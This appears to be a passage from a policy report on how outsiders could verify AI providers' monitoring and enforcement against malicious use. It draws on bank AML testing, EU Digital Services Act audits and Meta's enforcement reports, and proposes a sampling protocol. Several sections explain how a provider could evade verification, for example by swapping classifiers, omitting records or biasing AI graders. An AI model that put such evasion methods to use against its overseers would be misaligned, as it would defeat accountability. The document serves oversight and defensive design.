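Most work on secure access aims to protect the AI model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. Its matrix maps kinds of access, from sending prompts to altering the model, against risks such as model theft, jailbreaks and stolen passwords. Access that lets an outsider alter the model carries the most risk, but even limited access can help an attacker prepare.

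The scheme uses three levels of access from *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). At the lowest level, an evaluator can only query the model and read basic documentation. The middle level adds partial access to the model's internals, and the highest gives full access and comprehensive information about how the company built the model.

None of these levels fits a verifier of malicious-use monitoring, who may not need to see inside the model but has to read some of the company's most private files. The matrix has no category for user conversations or enforcement records. The closest is evaluation data, which includes safety test results. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidentally exposing these results as high, partly because they reveal known weaknesses. Files on misuse deserve at least the same rating, since they can also identify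 people.

The recommended security measures are still useful. They include passwords that expire automatically, physical security keys, session logs, and computers that block data exports. A verifier could adopt them all and add a rule about which staff may open a conversation.

### Letting software read the files

An AI system can read far more conversations than a person can and return only counts and summaries, as in Anthropic's 2026 research pilot. GovAI describes a similar approach in which AI graders process many transcripts and people check a smaller sample.

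The result depends on who controls the AI. A company that wrote the AI's instructions could tell it to decide doubtful cases in the company's favor, and a company that approved each finding could withhold embarrassing ones. The verifier should write the instructions, test the AI on cases with known answers, and count the findings the company blocks. The company could object to a finding that identified a user or explained how to evade detection, but not to one that made the company look bad.

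A secure computing environment can enforce such an agreement. It is a protected area of a processor that shields data from the machine's operator and produces a signed statement of which code is running. The verifier's program could read raw conversations there and release only the agreed totals. The signature would prove that the program ran unaltered, but not that the company had supplied every conversation. The company also owns the machines, and someone with physical access may be able to break the protection.

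*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses the readiness of twenty ways to monitor, verify or control a model while people use it. Fifteen of them, including usage records, output filters and rate limits, already rely on commercial products. Secure environments are on sale, but none of the four AI services compared offered them through its main interface for running models. Ansari expects that to take two to three years. Zero-knowledge proofs could show that a particular model produced an output without revealing the model, but they are probably five to ten years away for the largest models because they take too much computing power. Researchers have demonstrated them on small models, so they might be practical sooner for a compact classifier.

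The taxonomy also shows how much these tools depend on an honest provider. Ansari rates 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources, but none adequate and 17 inadequate against a state-level organization that runs the model itself and wants to deceive. These ratings are one researcher's judgment, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that current technology restrains dishonest customers much better than dishonest providers.

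Cryptographic records address the narrower problem of a company altering its files after learning which ones the verifier has chosen. Each night, the company would compute a digital fingerprint of that day's log and send it to the verifier. Any later change to the log would change the fingerprint. A structure called a Merkle tree lets one fingerprint cover 20,000 flags. The company can later prove that a particular flag was among them by supplying about 15 more fingerprints, without revealing the other flags.

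Web browsers already rely on fingerprinted logs to help expose fraudulent security certificates. Anthropic and Google sign parts of their models' reasoning to detect tampering, but those signatures cover individual exchanges, not decisions about accounts. Fingerprints would be easy to add to enforcement logs, but they can't show that an entry was true or that the company had recorded every flag before computing the fingerprint.

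### Was the verifier shown everything?

A verifier can correctly judge every file it receives and still reach the wrong conclusion if the company left out unfavorable ones. The verifier has to establish that the list it samples from is complete and that the system it tests is the one customers use.

Records can be incomplete even when a provider is honest. METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts they received from OpenAI, because test environments had restarted or stopped early. Coverage figures can also be misleading. According to GovAI, OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but the monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

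A verifier can check the monitoring log for gaps by comparing it with records the company keeps for another purpose. All four services in Ansari's comparison record usage for every request and also use those records for billing. If the billing system counts 50 million requests in a day and the classifier log contains 49.4 million scores, 600,000 requests went unscored or the log is missing entries. To hide the gap, the company would also have to falsify billing data, which customers and financial auditors can check. Free accounts generate no bills, so the verifier would have to check them against server logs, which are easier to alter unnoticed.

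The verifier could confirm which classifier is in use by having the company's machines pick 1,000 recent messages at random and run them through the classifier the verifier tested. If the new scores differ widely from those in the log, customers' messages went through a different system. The verifier should repeat this check without notice, because the company could swap classifiers later.

A second source of evidence matters because a platform can manipulate the interface it gives auditors. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, considers a platform that has to let auditors test whether its automated decisions discriminate. The platform could connect the auditors to a fair model while its customers got an unfair one. If the auditors see only the platform's answers, and these are fair enough to pass, no number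 of questions will reveal the unfair model.

Auditors can address this by comparing some of the platform's answers with a source the platform doesn't control. The source can be imperfect, as long as the auditors know how often it disagrees with an honest platform. The main experiment used a standard dataset, and the auditors had to infer people's gender from their names, which they did correctly 94.2% of the time. With 127 cross-checks among 750 queries, they had a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation.

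A method that is 94.2% accurate will produce an average of about 7 mismatches in 127 checks of an honest platform, and more than 12 only about 3% of the time. If the platform falsified a tenth of its answers, the auditors would expect about 19 mismatches and would see more than 12 about 94% of the time. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also prove that the method fails if the platform influences the estimate of accuracy, because it can then pass off its manipulation as ordinary error.

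A verifier of malicious-use monitoring could build a second source of evidence from planted accounts, users who volunteer their own histories, and police records of the referrals they received. Suppose it knows of 100 flagged accounts that the company can't distinguish from the rest. If the company secretly removed 10% of flagged accounts at random, the chance that all 100 would still be on the list is about 1 in 38,000. The chance would be about 5% if it removed 3%, and about 37% if it removed 1%. But a dishonest company would probably remove the cases it handled worst, so the known accounts should include some that it handled badly.

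### Data-protection rules in the EU and the US

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation would apply to both the provider and the verifier. For a voluntary check, they would probably rely on "legitimate interests" as their legal basis, which requires them to show that the check is necessary and that users' rights do not outweigh its purpose. A law requiring verification could give them a firmer basis.

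Data protection rules distinguish a "processor", which handles data on another organization's instructions, from a "controller", which decides why and how to use the data. An independent verifier chooses its own questions, so it would often be a controller with its own legal duties. These include informing the people whose data it uses, unless that would take disproportionate effort or seriously undermine the work. The provider could at least mention outside verification in its privacy notice.

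The contents of the files create a harder problem because conversations may reveal a user's health, religion, politics or sex life, and using such data requires an additional legal ground. Private organizations may generally use data about criminal offenses only under official control or where EU or national law permits it. A file that labels someone a suspected fraudster may well fall under this rule, so a voluntary verifier would need legal advice in each country and might need new legislation. Giving staff outside the EU remote access to the files can also count as a transfer abroad, so it would be simpler to read Europeans' files in Europe.

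The US has no general federal privacy law. The Stored Communications Act limits when services may disclose the contents of messages they carry or store for the public, with exceptions such as user consent. It is unclear how far the Act applies to chatbot conversations, so a careful provider would obtain consent through its terms of service. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises. California's privacy law requires contracts that limit what outside contractors may do with personal data, and federal health-privacy rules can apply when the customer is a hospital.

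Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in the US, with narrow exceptions. A verifier should therefore check the monitoring for these images through hash-matching logs and the reporting center's receipts, without opening the files.

### Customers whose conversations the provider doesn't store

Under zero data retention, a verifier cannot read conversations later, but it can still compare the number of requests with the number of classifier scores, because usage records contain no text. It can also open its own business account under the same terms, simulate misuse, keep a copy of what it sent, and check whether the provider's alerts match the tests.

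The same account can help test whether the provider deletes the data as promised. The verifier would send a few unusual phrases and later watch as staff search the provider's storage for them. Finding a phrase would show that the provider had broken its promise, but if none turns up, the provider may still have a copy in a system that nobody searched.

Under the newer designs, in which customers hold the conversations, the verifier could ask a random selection of customers to let it read the files behind their alerts. Customers with something to hide would probably refuse, so the verifier should report how many refused. For customers who store nothing, the verifier can test how the system responds, but it can't determine whether past alerts were right or how many real offenders the system missed.

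### A protocol for 400 flagged accounts

The invented provider with 20,000 flagged accounts can illustrate how these methods would work together. The verifier wants to find out whether the provider's staff handled flags correctly over six months.

1. **Agree on the rules.** Before the period starts, the company and the verifier publish the question, the policy that defines a violation, and the grounds on which the company may request a redaction. The company cannot veto the report.
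2. **Fix the log every night.** The company sends the verifier a fingerprint of each day's flags, including the account number, time, classifier version, score and decision. It sends no conversations. It keeps the text of flagged conversations until the review ends, as far as the law and its promises to users allow.
3. **Plant known accounts.** Testers run accounts that simulate misuse until 100 of them have received a warning or a ban, so the verifier knows that the company acted on them.
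4. **Check the list.** After six months, the verifier compares the log with usage records and looks for its 100 accounts. It then removes them from the list.
5. **Draw the sample.** The verifier uses a public random number, generated after the last fingerprint arrived, to choose 400 accounts. The company can't predict which ones it will need to produce.
6. **Match the files.** The verifier checks each log entry against its fingerprint. A missing file counts as a failure unless the company can show that it deleted the file on schedule.
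7. **Read on site.** Two cleared readers, whoever appoints them, judge every file separately on the company's computers. Software hides names and contact details. A reader can reveal a detail that might decide the case, and the system records the reason. At ten minutes a file, each reader needs about 67 hours. A third expert settles disagreements.
8. **Report emergencies.** A reader who finds an imminent threat that staff missed tells the company's referral team immediately.
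9. **Take out only the verdicts.** The readers leave with a sheet of case numbers, verdicts and review times. The company has five working days to object to anything that could identify a user or help an offender, and the verifier decides whether to remove it.
10. **Publish the result.** The public report gives the number of correct, wrong and late decisions for each kind of misuse, how often the readers disagreed, and how many redactions the company requested. It omits thresholds and methods of evasion. The company receives those details privately, with a deadline for fixing the weaknesses, after which the verifier tests them again.

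## What have audits of online platforms and banks achieved?

No one has run such a protocol at an AI provider, but outsiders already check how some other companies police their users. The accounting firm EY has tested the enforcement figures that Meta publishes for Facebook and Instagram. EU law requires the largest online platforms to be independently audited every year. US law requires banks to have their monitoring for money laundering independently tested. These checks have found wrong figures, late decisions and missing procedures, but none estimates the share of offenders a company catches.

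### Meta's enforcement figures

Meta publishes a quarterly report on how it enforces its rules against content such as hate speech and terrorist propaganda. In August 2020 it promised an outside assessment of the report, and EY delivered its opinion in May 2022. The opinion appears in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting*, together with the figures for the last quarter of 2021. EY examined whether Meta had sound controls over preparing the figures and whether it had calculated them according to its own definitions.

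Sarang's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* describes EY's assessment from Meta's side. EY inspected records, recalculated figures and had access to dozens of employees, including engineers and data scientists. It also assessed Meta's controls, including the practice of computing each figure at least twice with separate programs and investigating any difference above 0.1%. EY concluded that the figures were "fairly stated, in all material respects", which in auditing means they contain no error large enough to mislead a reader.

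EY's opinion gave no assurance about Meta's rules, or about how Meta identified, labeled and acted on content that broke them. If a moderator deleted a harmless joke as hate speech, EY's task was to check that Meta had counted the deletion, not to judge whether the joke deserved it. The assessment also excluded any hate speech that Meta had never noticed.

| Facebook, October–December 2021 | Share of views showing it | Pieces Meta acted on | Found before a user reported it | Pieces restored |
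|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.02–0.03% | 17.4 million | 95.9% | 293,000 |
| Bullying and harassment | 0.11–0.12% | 8.2 million | 58.8% | 363,900 |
| Terrorist propaganda | At most 0.05% | 7.7 million | 97.7% | 57,400 |
| Child sexual exploitation | Not published | 19.8 million | 99.0% | 180,500 |

The fourth column shows what Meta calls the "proactive rate", the share of the content it acted on that its own software found first. Meta uses this rate as an indicator of how effectively it detects violations, but it isn't recall, because it leaves out violations that Meta didn't act on. Suppose that 1,000 posts break a rule and Meta removes 100 of them, 96 of which its software found first. The proactive rate is 96%, although 900 of the posts are still online. The rate would also be 96% if Meta removed all 1,000 and its software had found 960 of them first. An auditor could truthfully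 call the figure fairly stated in both cases.

The second column, prevalence, is more informative because it includes content that nobody flagged. Meta samples views, counting one each time someone sees a piece of content. At least two people label each sampled item, and a third settles any disagreement. The hate speech figure means that two or three of every 10,000 views were of hate speech. For very rare violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit. The samples come from parts of the services that account for more than 90% of views, but they don't cover every language.

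Prevalence can't be converted into recall either, because Meta counts violations in views and removals in pieces of content. One post seen by a million people affects prevalence as much as a million posts seen once each. A platform could therefore keep prevalence low by quickly removing popular posts, even if it missed most of the others. Counting views is reasonable for a social network, where harm often grows with the audience. But a chatbot conversation usually has one reader, and instructions for making a poison are no less dangerous when only one person reads them. An AI provider could copy Meta's sampling and double review, but it would have to count conversations or accounts instead of views.

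AI providers also can't rely on user reports as much as Facebook does. Of the bullying that Facebook acted on, users reported about 41% before Meta found it. The targets of bullying can see the post and complain, but someone who receives a fraudulent letter rarely knows that a chatbot wrote it. An AI provider therefore has to find much more of the misuse itself.

Meta can also make the opposite error and punish people who have done nothing wrong, and reports in 2026 described wrongful account bans at the company. EY's assessment could not have settled such complaints, because it did not cover whether Meta's decisions were right. The count of restored content gives a rough idea of the problem. In one quarter, Facebook restored about 180,500 pieces of content that it had removed as child sexual exploitation, or roughly 0.9% of the number it acted on. Users had appealed only about 800 removals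 in that category, partly because Meta did not offer appeals for child exploitation imagery. Meta evidently found most of these mistakes itself, and the figure leaves out any it never found. An AI provider's appeals data also leave out undiscovered mistakes, especially where the accusation is most serious and the provider offers no appeal.

Meta does not appear to have published a second assessment of this kind. Sarang wrote in 2022 that the company looked forward to expanding outside scrutiny and would begin measuring the accuracy of its enforcement decisions. EY examined Facebook and Instagram again two years later, but this time because a law required it.

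### Yearly audits under EU law

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires every platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor each year. The European Commission added ChatGPT to the search engines covered by this rule in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The auditor checks whether the company meets dozens of obligations. Several resemble the duties of an AI provider's enforcement team, such as suspending repeat offenders, handling complaints and telling the police about suspected threats to life. The auditor rates compliance with each obligation as positive, positive with comments, or negative.

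The first audit reports came out in late 2024 and the second round a year later. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two rounds. KPMG is one of the main auditors, so it has an interest in how the audit system is perceived.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines covered | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
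| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

More than four in five companies failed overall in 2025, although only 6% of the conclusions on single obligations were negative. The main reason, according to *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), is that one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. If failures were independent, a company with 80 obligations and a 94% chance of passing each would pass all of them less than 1% of the time. Even with a 99% chance on each, it would fail overall more than half the time. In practice, failures cluster at certain companies, which is why a few companies pass overall.

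Readers therefore learn very little from the overall opinion. In 2025, for example, X's auditor reached no negative conclusion on any single obligation but still gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open Commission investigations. Facebook and Instagram were in a similar position, but their auditor gave no overall opinion. A single grade for an AI provider's monitoring would have the same problem if a late reply to one appeal counted as much as a classifier that had stopped working.

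The detailed findings are much more useful. KPMG reports that some platforms lacked the technical means to track repeat offenders, and that others monitored only a narrow range of illegal content when deciding whom to suspend. Platforms also have a duty to alert the police to threats to life, and auditors found serious delays, slow manual sorting and keyword lists that missed threats. An AI provider could have any of these problems, and an outsider would not notice them from reading its policy.

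Auditors also found errors in published figures. At Zalando, an online fashion store, they applied the company's own methods to its internal data and got different numbers from the published ones. Booking.com had misreported the number of government orders it received about illegal products. LinkedIn had no documented list of the systems that produced its figures, so its auditor could not tell whether the figures were right. These findings are the clearest achievements of the EU audits, and auditors could easily use the same method on AI providers. With access to the original records, an auditor could recount Anthropic's 11.4 million bans and break them down by reason.

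### Whose standard, and how much testing?

The audits depend heavily on definitions that the platforms write. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of the 2024 reports and found that EY's audit of Facebook generally repeated the words of the law and added Meta's own definitions where they existed. For example, the law requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook sets the threshold at seven violations in a year and then blocks the user for 24 hours in the country concerned, which Holznagel considers lenient. EY had agreed with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation, so it would also have had to accept a threshold of 70 violations.

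Publishing the definition has some value, because Facebook's threshold became public only through the audit. But an AI provider that defined "credible threat" for its own auditor could choose a definition that makes the audit easy to pass, so the auditor should at least say whether the definition is reasonable.

Holznagel also criticizes how little the auditors seem to have tested. EY reported, for example, that it had inspected "a submission" through Facebook's form for reporting illegal content and confirmed that the sender received an automatic reply. If the form failed to send one reply in ten, a single test would have a 90% chance of missing the fault. EY may have done more than it described. Holznagel would have liked auditors to send large numbers of test reports, as testers did under an earlier German law, and to try to get around the platforms' safeguards.

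The auditors' exclusion of algorithms would cause the most trouble in an audit of an AI provider. In its audit of YouTube, EY stated that it gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the company's algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording in other audits. Holznagel's complaint is about the systems that recommend videos and posts, but the same exclusion in an audit of malicious-use monitoring would leave out the classifiers, which make up the entire first stage of detection.

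Audit methods also varied. Only some audit firms listed the test they used for each obligation. Some examined a company's internal controls, while others mostly checked samples of individual decisions. According to Zornetta, few compared a platform's published totals with the public EU database in which platforms must record each decision to restrict content, although doing so could expose inconsistencies.

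Even counting the failures is difficult. KPMG found at least one negative conclusion for every company in the 2024 round except Wikipedia. Zornetta's table of the same 19 reports lists no failed obligation for 11 of them, presumably because she sorts the auditors' mixed conclusions differently. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions in 2024 to the highest share of any platform in 2025. Part of this jump may come from KPMG's way of counting, so a reader can't tell how much Wikipedia's compliance changed. Wikipedia's auditor judged whole articles of the law at once, and KPMG applied each judgment to every obligation in the article.

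### When the auditor is critical

In 2024 the consulting firm FTI audited X and wrote the round's most critical report on how a platform manages risk. It found that X had not properly examined how its recommendations, moderation and advertising contributed to risks such as the spread of illegal content. X said that it had assessed the risks from its use of data, but it did not produce the assessment. According to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these matters, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might interpret the law differently, and then replaced FTI with BDO. BDO withheld its conclusions on the obligations under investigation.

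X broke no rule by changing auditors, and some other EU audit systems require companies to do so from time to time. AliExpress, the only other platform to switch between the two rounds, seems to have moved to FTI rather than away from it. Zornetta lists FTI as the auditor of its December 2025 report and KPMG as its auditor the year before. FTI was also not always the strictest auditor. It found that X gave researchers proper access to public data, after the Commission had accused X of failing to do so. Still, a company that can replace a critical auditor with one whose policy is to stay silent can easily avoid unfavourable findings, and AI providers could do the same under a voluntary scheme.

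The auditors have reasons for their caution. EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong to an industry group that advises members, in many cases, to give no conclusion on an obligation that the Commission is investigating, arguing that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. The firms have a stronger case on the missing definitions. Before the rules took effect, large audit firms warned that leaving auditors to write their own criteria would make results hard to compare and could undermine their independence. The law also demands "reasonable assurance", so auditors must positively confirm that a company complies, and few precedents exist for doing that with anything as complicated as content moderation.

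The argument about unseen evidence is weaker, since an auditor can always state what it examined and add that others may know more. Declining to give a conclusion also leaves the public without an answer where it most needs one. In 2024, AliExpress's auditor gave no conclusion on the company's duties to assess and reduce risk because the Commission was investigating them. According to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*, the Commission has since found that AliExpress's system for detecting illegal products did not work properly and that the company did not properly enforce its penalties for sellers. It fined AliExpress €550 million. The first audit had given no conclusion on the kind of failure that a verifier of AI monitoring would look for. An auditor who followed the same reasoning at OpenAI could decline to judge its police referrals because of the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits.

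It is hard to establish whether the audits have made platforms safer. Negative conclusions on individual obligations fell by almost half between the two rounds, and for the duty to explain removals they fell from 26% to 5%. Companies probably fixed some problems, though KPMG found limited evidence that the corrections would last. Pornhub shows how little an audit can do alone, since Scott and Jahangir (2026) write in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the site again refused to check the ages of all its visitors, and that FTI rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. They also point out that the reports, not all of which had appeared by December 1, do not address whether users are safe.

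Outsiders can correct a weak audit of a public platform more easily than one of an AI provider. EY did not object to Facebook's option for turning off personalized recommendations, but campaigners who tried it noticed that their choice did not last. Journalists and researchers can also find illegal posts that a platform has left online. They can't search other people's conversations with a chatbot, so an auditor's mistake could easily go unnoticed for years.

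### How banks look for money laundering

Bank monitoring resembles AI monitoring more closely, because both happen in private. Software compares customers' transactions with suspicious patterns, which banks call scenarios, and raises an alert when one matches. Investigators review the alerts and decide whether to report the customer to the authorities, and the bank may also close the account. Banks can fail at each step in much the same ways as AI providers.

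The main difference is that US banks are legally required to do this work and have it tested. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), the Treasury bureau's decision against TD Bank, summarizes the requirements. A bank needs internal controls, independent testing, a named officer in charge, staff training and checks on its customers. It must report any cash transaction above $10,000 within 15 days, and suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more generally within 30 days of first detecting the grounds for suspicion.

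By law, a transaction is suspicious if the bank has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to avoid the reporting rules. A transaction also qualifies if it appears to have no lawful purpose or to be unusual for that customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. Investigators still need judgment to apply this test, but they start from the same written rule, whereas AI providers have no common definition of a malicious conversation.

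The testers may be outside specialists or the bank's own auditors, as long as they don't run the work they examine. They usually begin by checking that the bank's risk assessment fits its business. They then check whether transactions from every product reach the monitoring software, and whether the software's scenarios and thresholds suit the kinds of crime the bank is likely to face. They sample alerts, including some that investigators dismissed, and judge whether the decisions were sound and the reports were on time. They also review staffing and training, and present their findings to the board or one of its committees.

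These tests check whether a bank complies with its obligations, but they don't measure what share of money launderers it catches. The law gives testers the right to inspect a company and lets a regulator punish the company for what they find.

### How TD Bank's gap lasted

In October 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the US, pleaded guilty to criminal charges over its monitoring. The US Department of Justice called it the first national bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money. The bank agreed to pay $1.8 billion to settle the criminal case, and FinCEN imposed a separate $1.3 billion penalty. TD Bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's account.

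The bank's alert system worked but covered only a small part of its business. From January 2018 to April 2024, 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored. The software lacked the codes needed to monitor 98% of domestic electronic transfers, such as payroll and bill payments, and it skipped nearly all paper checks. If criminal money had been spread evenly across the bank's transactions, a perfect system monitoring the other 8% would have caught only 8% of it. Criminals who noticed which transactions went unquestioned could have evaded detection even more often. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023, one of them with the help of five employees.

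TD Bank installed the software in 2008 with the vendor's standard scenarios, without considering whether they suited its products. Within a few years it knew that coverage was inadequate, and outside reviewers later told it the same. It added a dozen scenarios between 2013 and 2015. FinCEN found that the officer in charge knew by 2017 that the system did not cover checks. But the bank had paused changes to its scenarios while it upgraded the software, a project that ran two years late. It then decided to replace the system and paused changes again. The replacement did not start operating until August 2024.

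The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, examined TD Bank regularly, and in 2013 the bank paid a FinCEN penalty for failing to report a fraud. ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty* notes that federal regulators and the bank's internal auditors had both raised concerns about its monitoring. But IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* describes the monitoring program as "effectively static" from 2014 through 2022.

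Part of the explanation is that some of the tests were poor. FinCEN concluded that the bank's independent testing failed to identify important gaps, and the OCC (2024) listed testing among the bank's deficiencies. Even careful review of sampled alerts would not have revealed the problem, because every alert came from the small part of the business that the software screened. The testers needed to compare a list of everything the bank processed with a list of everything it monitored. That check would also have caught the lapse on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

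People who knew about the problems also did not fix them. Managers had orders to keep costs flat, and two of them listed doing so as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments. Senior staff who knew of the coverage gaps rarely told their superiors and did not tell FinCEN how extensive the gaps were. An audit finding is of little use if it goes only to managers who would have to exceed their budget to act on it. Fortune (2024) reported that parts of the program "appeared adequate on paper", so someone who read only the policies could well have been satisfied.

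Review and enforcement were failing too. In 2018 the bank had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts and handled fewer than 60% of alerts on time. When a senior executive called this worrying, the head of the global program responded in part by looking for ways to make reviews less rigorous. Less rigorous reviews would have shortened the backlog without helping the bank catch anyone, but an auditor who measured only how quickly staff closed alerts would have recorded progress.

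The bank was also slow to close accounts after deciding that a customer was too risky to keep. Until about the summer of 2019, one employee reviewed all the requests to close retail accounts. Between 2018 and 2021, accounts awaiting closure received more than $5 billion. One brokerage firm, which the bank had identified as conducting over $200 million in suspicious foreign activity, kept its accounts for about nine months after investigators asked to close them. The equivalent test at an AI provider is to measure the time between the decision to ban a user and that user's last message.

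TD Bank sometimes learned about crimes from the police. More than $300 million tied to an investment fraud passed through the bank from 2018 to 2023. The bank began reporting the activity only after law enforcement inquired about it in 2021, and at first it reported about 1% of the suspicious transactions. In another case, an analyst flagged a clothing company that was handling $8 million to $20 million in cash each quarter, even during the pandemic. The officer in charge responded only by asking to receive the report less often. Prosecutors later charged a man linked to the company over an illegal money-transfer business.

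### What AI providers could borrow from banks

An AI provider could adopt several of these requirements without reporting any more users. It could give one named person authority over detection, review and bans, and the budget to carry them out. At TD Bank, by contrast, the officer legally responsible for monitoring had no direct control over the head of the monitoring technology. The provider could also have its testers report every unresolved weakness to the board, with a deadline for fixing it.

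Banks' reporting rules would transfer badly to chatbot providers. A bank must report a transaction when it has reason to suspect a crime. If a chatbot provider had to do the same with conversations, it would report a huge number of novelists, students and people in distress to the police. Conversations also reveal much more than payments do, and usually contain no fixed quantity, such as $10,000 in cash, that could serve as a reporting threshold. Banks also have an easier task because they verify their customers' identities, so someone whose account they close can't return simply by using a new email address.

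In its settlement with TD Bank, FinCEN required the bank to hire an independent consultant to search its old transactions for those it should have reported. This "lookback" could eventually show how much suspicious activity the bank's monitoring missed, at least where the consultant can still recognize it. It is possible because US banks generally have to keep transaction records for five years. An AI provider that deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days could not do the same, and would have to sample conversations regularly before deleting them.

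## Does any law or agreement require verification?

A US statute requires banks to let outsiders test their monitoring, but no AI law discussed here yet requires providers to have their malicious-use monitoring and enforcement independently verified. Some laws make companies publish safety documents, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Most of these laws deal with dangerous models and very large disasters, so they cover the routine work of finding and banning criminals only partly, if at all.

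| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it covers | Outside check | Does the check reach monitoring and enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models | The European Commission may evaluate a model, but there is no routine audit | Possibly, for large-scale risks |
| Safety chapter of the EU code of practice | Voluntary | Providers that signed it | Independent evaluation of the most capable models, with exceptions | Some safeguards, but not bans or referrals |
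| EU Digital Services Act | In force; ChatGPT added in August 2026 | Very large platforms and search engines | Yearly independent audit | Partly, through illegal content and manipulation of the service |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | None required | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; applies from January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers | None required | No |
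| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | Large frontier developers | Yearly independent audit | Probably only where the company's safety framework does |
| SAFE AI Act | Proposed (discussion draft) | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside companies | Possibly, depending on the evaluators' remit |
| FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act | Proposed | Frontier developers | Government evaluations | Mainly aimed at dangerous models |
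| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Developers that take part | Government access before release | No, because the model has no customers yet |
| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by December 31, 2026 | Six companies | External auditor | Not mentioned |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | Ten companies and six countries | Outside testing "where appropriate" | Left open |

### European law

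The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must test them, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The Act does not require providers to hire an auditor, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code, and appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

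These powers are strong, but they apply mostly to models. An expert who queries a model and reads its code still can't tell whether anyone reviewed flagged activity. The power to demand documents could provide some of this information. For example, if the Commission suspected that a provider was failing to stop people seeking biological weapons, it could ask for classifier logs and review times. It would struggle to justify the same request for ordinary fraud, which is rarely a systemic risk as the Act defines it. The Act also has no general requirement to publish an evaluation's findings.

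The safety chapter of the code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, goes further. The code names monitoring of inputs and outputs as one possible safeguard and expects companies to examine whether their safeguards work and how easily people could get around them. Signatories must also let qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, a June 2026 proposal for a US law, mentions that American companies have signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

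Those evaluators get access to the model but not to the enforcement team's records. The public gets summaries of the company's safety framework and model reports, and only where publication helps reduce a systemic risk. The code requires every signatory to consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. It therefore covers hacking, but probably not a fraud such as a fake law firm.

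The Digital Services Act requires the kind of audit that the AI Act lacks, and it now covers ChatGPT as a search engine. The auditor is entitled to see all relevant data, enter the company's premises and question its staff. The company must publish the report but may remove confidential details. A newly listed service has four months before the duties begin, then about a year until its first audit is due, and up to three months to publish the result, so the public will probably not see an audit report on ChatGPT before late 2027.

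ChatGPT's auditor will also have fewer duties to check than Facebook's does. The rules on suspending repeat offenders and alerting the police to threats to life apply to services that host users' content, such as Facebook. A search engine has to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content, including risks from people who deliberately manipulate the service. An auditor could use that duty to ask how OpenAI detects influence operations that exploit ChatGPT's search results. The duty would be harder to apply to a user who plans a shooting in a private conversation.

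The Act covers some other chatbots through the service that hosts them. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding the chatbot Grok to its platform. A chatbot that runs as a separate product does not have to be audited unless the Commission lists it too.

### Three American states

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When it releases a new model, the company must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, though it could comply by reporting that they were hardly involved.

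New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach. Schwab, in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, objects that a company complies whether it uses a rigorous evaluator or a cursory consultant, and doesn't have to show the regulator the findings. Companies will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The reports will go to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which Schwab thinks lacks the expertise to use them.

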